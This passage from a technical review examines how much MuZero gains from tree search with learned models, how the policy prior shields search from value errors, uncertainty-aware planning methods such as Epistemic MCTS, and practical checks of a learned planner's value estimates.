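Hamrick and colleagues measured how much MuZero gains from search during training and testing, using eight tasks and a scale on which 0% is a random policy and 100% is full MuZero. An agent that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search when tested had a median score of 46.7%. Deeper search during training, both to compute learning targets and to choose actions, raised this to 90.3%. Searching during testing added the remaining 9.7 points.

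Search at test time made little difference in most tasks but was crucial in Acrobot and Go. Agents whose search was limited to two steps during training still learned reasonably good policies in Sokoban and Go, so much of MuZero's strength does not depend on value estimates far from the root of the search tree.

Hamrick and colleagues then gave the trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, in tests that left out Go. With its usual search of 10 to 50 simulations, depending on the task, MuZero scored 7.4 points higher than without search. With 625 simulations, it scored a median of 4.7 points lower than with its usual search. Scores on Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly with more simulations, scores on Minipacman got worse, and the other tasks showed no overall effect.

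Replacing the learned model with the real simulator should remove any harm from errors in imagined states, but the median gain over the baseline was only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with a score that more than doubled with 625 simulations. But the simulator gave that agent information no player has, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

Search might help more in unfamiliar situations, where the policy network is less reliable. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Planning with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. With the real simulator, scores improved somewhat more and began to decline only at 3,125 simulations. Errors in the learned model evidently caused the earlier drop, but the later one must have come from the value and policy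 networks.

Another experiment shows how large those value errors can be. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one level before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even in the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations let an agent try each action once and choose the one with the highest value. An agent that did this performed much worse than one that just followed the policy network. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that actions the policy rarely chooses are more likely to have large value errors.

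### Search with and without a policy prior

He and colleagues tested how much MuZero's search depends on its policy prior. They ran tree search in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout with both the learned model and the true one, and tested each model with both the trained prior and a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They called search with a uniform prior "free search".

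Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Adding the trained prior helped a great deal. With it, a large enough search with the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, although the gain was small compared with the gain from the true model. In Breakout, more simulations improved the score, but the search never outperformed the policy network.

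In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the prior helped more with the learned model than with the true one, and its advantage did not shrink quickly as the search grew. A good prior speeds up any search by directing it to promising actions, but that alone should help about equally with both models, and the advantage should shrink with more search. This led He and colleagues to suspect that the prior also keeps the search away from the model's errors. When they checked this in Cart Pole with an agent early in training, the imagined sequences had smaller errors when the trained prior guided the search.

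MuZero's selection formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the best action at a node has an average value of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an untried action starts at 0. If the untried action has a prior of 0.25, the search tries it after about six visits to the node. If its prior is 0.01, the search tries it only after about 2,150 visits, so a search of 50 simulations would never try it.

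This could help explain why performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman declined only after thousands of simulations. Larger searches reach actions that the prior excludes from smaller ones, and the value estimates for those actions are less reliable. Larger searches also go deeper, which could cause the same decline. Recording the prior and depth of each visited node would help separate the two causes. The exact thresholds would differ for Guei and colleagues' models, because the Gumbel version of MuZero selects actions somewhat differently.

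The experiment by He and colleagues was a severe test of the learned model. To isolate the model, they replaced the value network's estimates at the ends of branches with sums of predicted rewards along random actions. The planning horizon was 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, although training had unrolled those models for only ten and five steps, respectively. Random actions are also often ones the agent would not choose. The complete failure of free search therefore does not show that MuZero's usual search would fail with a uniform prior.

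The two explanations are compatible. The prior can keep the search among familiar actions, where the errors are small, and averaging can then cancel some of the remaining error. The explanations imply different results when the search goes beyond familiar actions. If averaging were the main correction, the search should recover from bad values there by averaging more of them. The results so far count against this. When He and colleagues removed the prior but kept the averaging, the search did not recover with more simulations in two of three tasks. Breadth-first search is weaker evidence on this point because it removes most of the averaging along with the prior.

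Nobody has run the most direct test, which would be MuZero's normal search with the value network in place and a uniform prior, in Go, where the evidence for averaging is best. If playing strength still rose steadily with the number of simulations, more of the improvement could be attributed to averaging. The test would need a control that searches with the exact rules, because a uniform prior makes any search less efficient.

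Planning therefore does not reliably correct errors. In Go, planning with a learned model works about as well as planning with the rules. In several other tasks, larger searches either do not improve performance or reduce it, and the prior seems to prevent errors that the search could not correct.

### Tracking uncertainty during search

A policy prior protects the search from wrong value estimates only indirectly, because it can give an action a low probability for reasons other than a lack of data. Other methods estimate how uncertain each value is and use that uncertainty in the search.

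Oren and colleagues' method, Epistemic MCTS, stores a variance with every predicted reward and value. "Epistemic" uncertainty is the kind that comes from limited data. When a simulation sends its value back up the tree, it sends the combined variance too, and the search ranks actions by

$$q(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where q is the usual average value and σ is the average standard deviation of the simulations that passed through the action. With a positive β the search seeks out uncertain actions, and with a negative β it avoids them.

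Suppose the better move again has an estimate of 0.6, with a σ of 0.05, and the worse move has an inflated estimate of 0.7, with a σ of 0.2. A β of −1 gives scores of 0.55 and 0.5, so the search chooses the better move. A β of 1 gives 0.65 and 0.9, so the agent tries the worse move, which is worth only 0.5, and training can then correct the estimate.

In Epistemic MCTS, Oren and colleagues treat the errors of different simulations as correlated, because all the simulations use the same network. If 100 simulations had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of 0.02, but Epistemic MCTS keeps it at 0.2. The method assumes that predictions are right on average, so it can account for correlated errors but not for a bias that the variance does not reflect.

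The experiments tested exploration, using a positive β. In Deep Sea, an agent crosses a grid and finds the reward only by making the right choice at every step. Ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero were practically unable to solve it. Epistemic MCTS solved it in fewer attempts than a version that estimated uncertainty without carrying it through the search. With MuZero, that version solved a 40-by-40 grid in only two of five runs and never solved a 50-by-50 grid.

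Oren and colleagues also tested AlphaZero on writing short programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the agent got a reward only for a correct program. With Epistemic MCTS, it needed far fewer samples to solve the harder of two tasks. These results show that uncertainty estimates can direct an agent to places where it needs more data. They propose the cautious version, with a negative β, to reduce overestimated values, but they did not test it.

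Chen and colleagues built caution into their search. Their agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it cannot test a doubtful value by acting. It trains several models on the same data and gives more weight to those that better predict the transitions it encounters. For example, leaving aside reward predictions, if two models start with equal weight and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to a transition, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2.

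All the models may be wrong in places that the data does not cover, so the search also subtracts a penalty from each reward:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\cdot \mathrm{std}\left[r^{i} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,Q(s'^{\,i},a')\right]_{i=1}^{K}$$

Each of the K models predicts a reward and a next state, and the term in brackets is the total return estimated from them. The penalty is λ times the standard deviation of these estimates. If four models give 5, 5, 5 and 9, the standard deviation is about 1.7.

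Chen and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed the best earlier methods on twelve simulated robot tasks and three tasks that involved controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The method combines search, several models, changing weights and the penalty, so the overall result does not show how much the penalty contributed.

Their penalty measures disagreement about value, whereas some earlier methods penalised disagreement about the next state. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the value-based penalty gives performance estimates closer to real outcomes. The choice also matters for states like those in the Gomoku experiment. A measure of a state's unfamiliarity would probably be high after the end of a game, although MuZero's values there are right for about ten moves. Suppose a penalty based on unfamiliarity is 0.3 for a winning move with a value of 1,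 and 0.05 for a move that continues the game and has a value of 0.8. After subtracting the penalties, the search would score the winning move 0.7 and the other 0.75, so it would choose to continue the game. If several models predicted the same winner, a penalty for disagreement about value would be close to zero.

Other recent methods also use uncertainty in planning. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) decides which branches to select and expand using the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. *Look Before Leap* (2025) considers both uncertainty and reward several steps ahead, and reports better performance on every task tested. Exploring uncertain situations also gave its model more informative training data.

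Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, change how the search combines values so that its plans still work well if the real transitions and rewards differ from the simulator's. They prove that the estimate at the root converges at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of simulations, which is about as fast as in standard tree search. They also report robust performance in planning problems where transitions and rewards are significantly uncertain. This type of guarantee requires choosing a range of possible models that includes the real environment. The search can still be overconfident if the range is too narrow, and its plans may be needlessly cautious if the range is too wide.

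### Checks before relying on a learned planner

To test a model's value estimates at different depths, a user can take recorded episodes that the model did not train on, unroll the model along the real actions, and compare the value at each step with the return that followed. The test should go as deep as the search does, which is often well beyond the number of steps unrolled in training. Comparing with real returns also catches errors that encoded and unrolled states share.

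Errors should be averaged with their signs, because squaring them hides any bias. With 500 independent episodes and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of about 0.02, so a bias of 0.1 would be easy to detect. Grouping positions by the value of their encoded state also helps, because if values move towards neutral with depth, good positions are undervalued and bad ones overvalued, and these errors can cancel in an overall average.

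**Unlikely actions.** Recorded episodes contain few actions with a low prior, so the user has to try some, preferably in a simulator. After each one, the agent can continue with its normal policy, and the user can compare the return with the value the model predicted for the action. A difference in bias between likely and unlikely actions matters most. If the values of likely actions are right and those of unlikely ones are 0.2 too high, a larger search may choose unlikely actions that are worse.

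Running the planner with different numbers of simulations is a useful second check. If scores fall as the number of simulations grows, and the chosen actions become less likely under the prior, errors in the values of unlikely actions are a probable cause. Limiting the search to the number of simulations that scored best is a simple precaution, though the best number may differ in unfamiliar situations.

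**Invalid states.** For a game with a fixed result, the user can repeat the Gomoku test by unrolling the model past the end of the game. The extra moves should include both random moves and those the search prefers, because the choice of moves may affect how many steps stay accurate. The user should also measure how much of a typical search tree lies past the end, because ten accurate steps are enough only if few branches go more than ten steps beyond it.

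An illegal move in mid-game has no correct value to compare with the model's estimate, but the user can still measure its effect on decisions. To do so, the user can run each search twice from the same position, once as usual and once with a rules program that removes illegal moves and stops at finished positions. If the chosen move rarely changes, the invalid states do little harm at that search size. If it often changes, a match between the two versions would show whether the invalid states weaken the planner.
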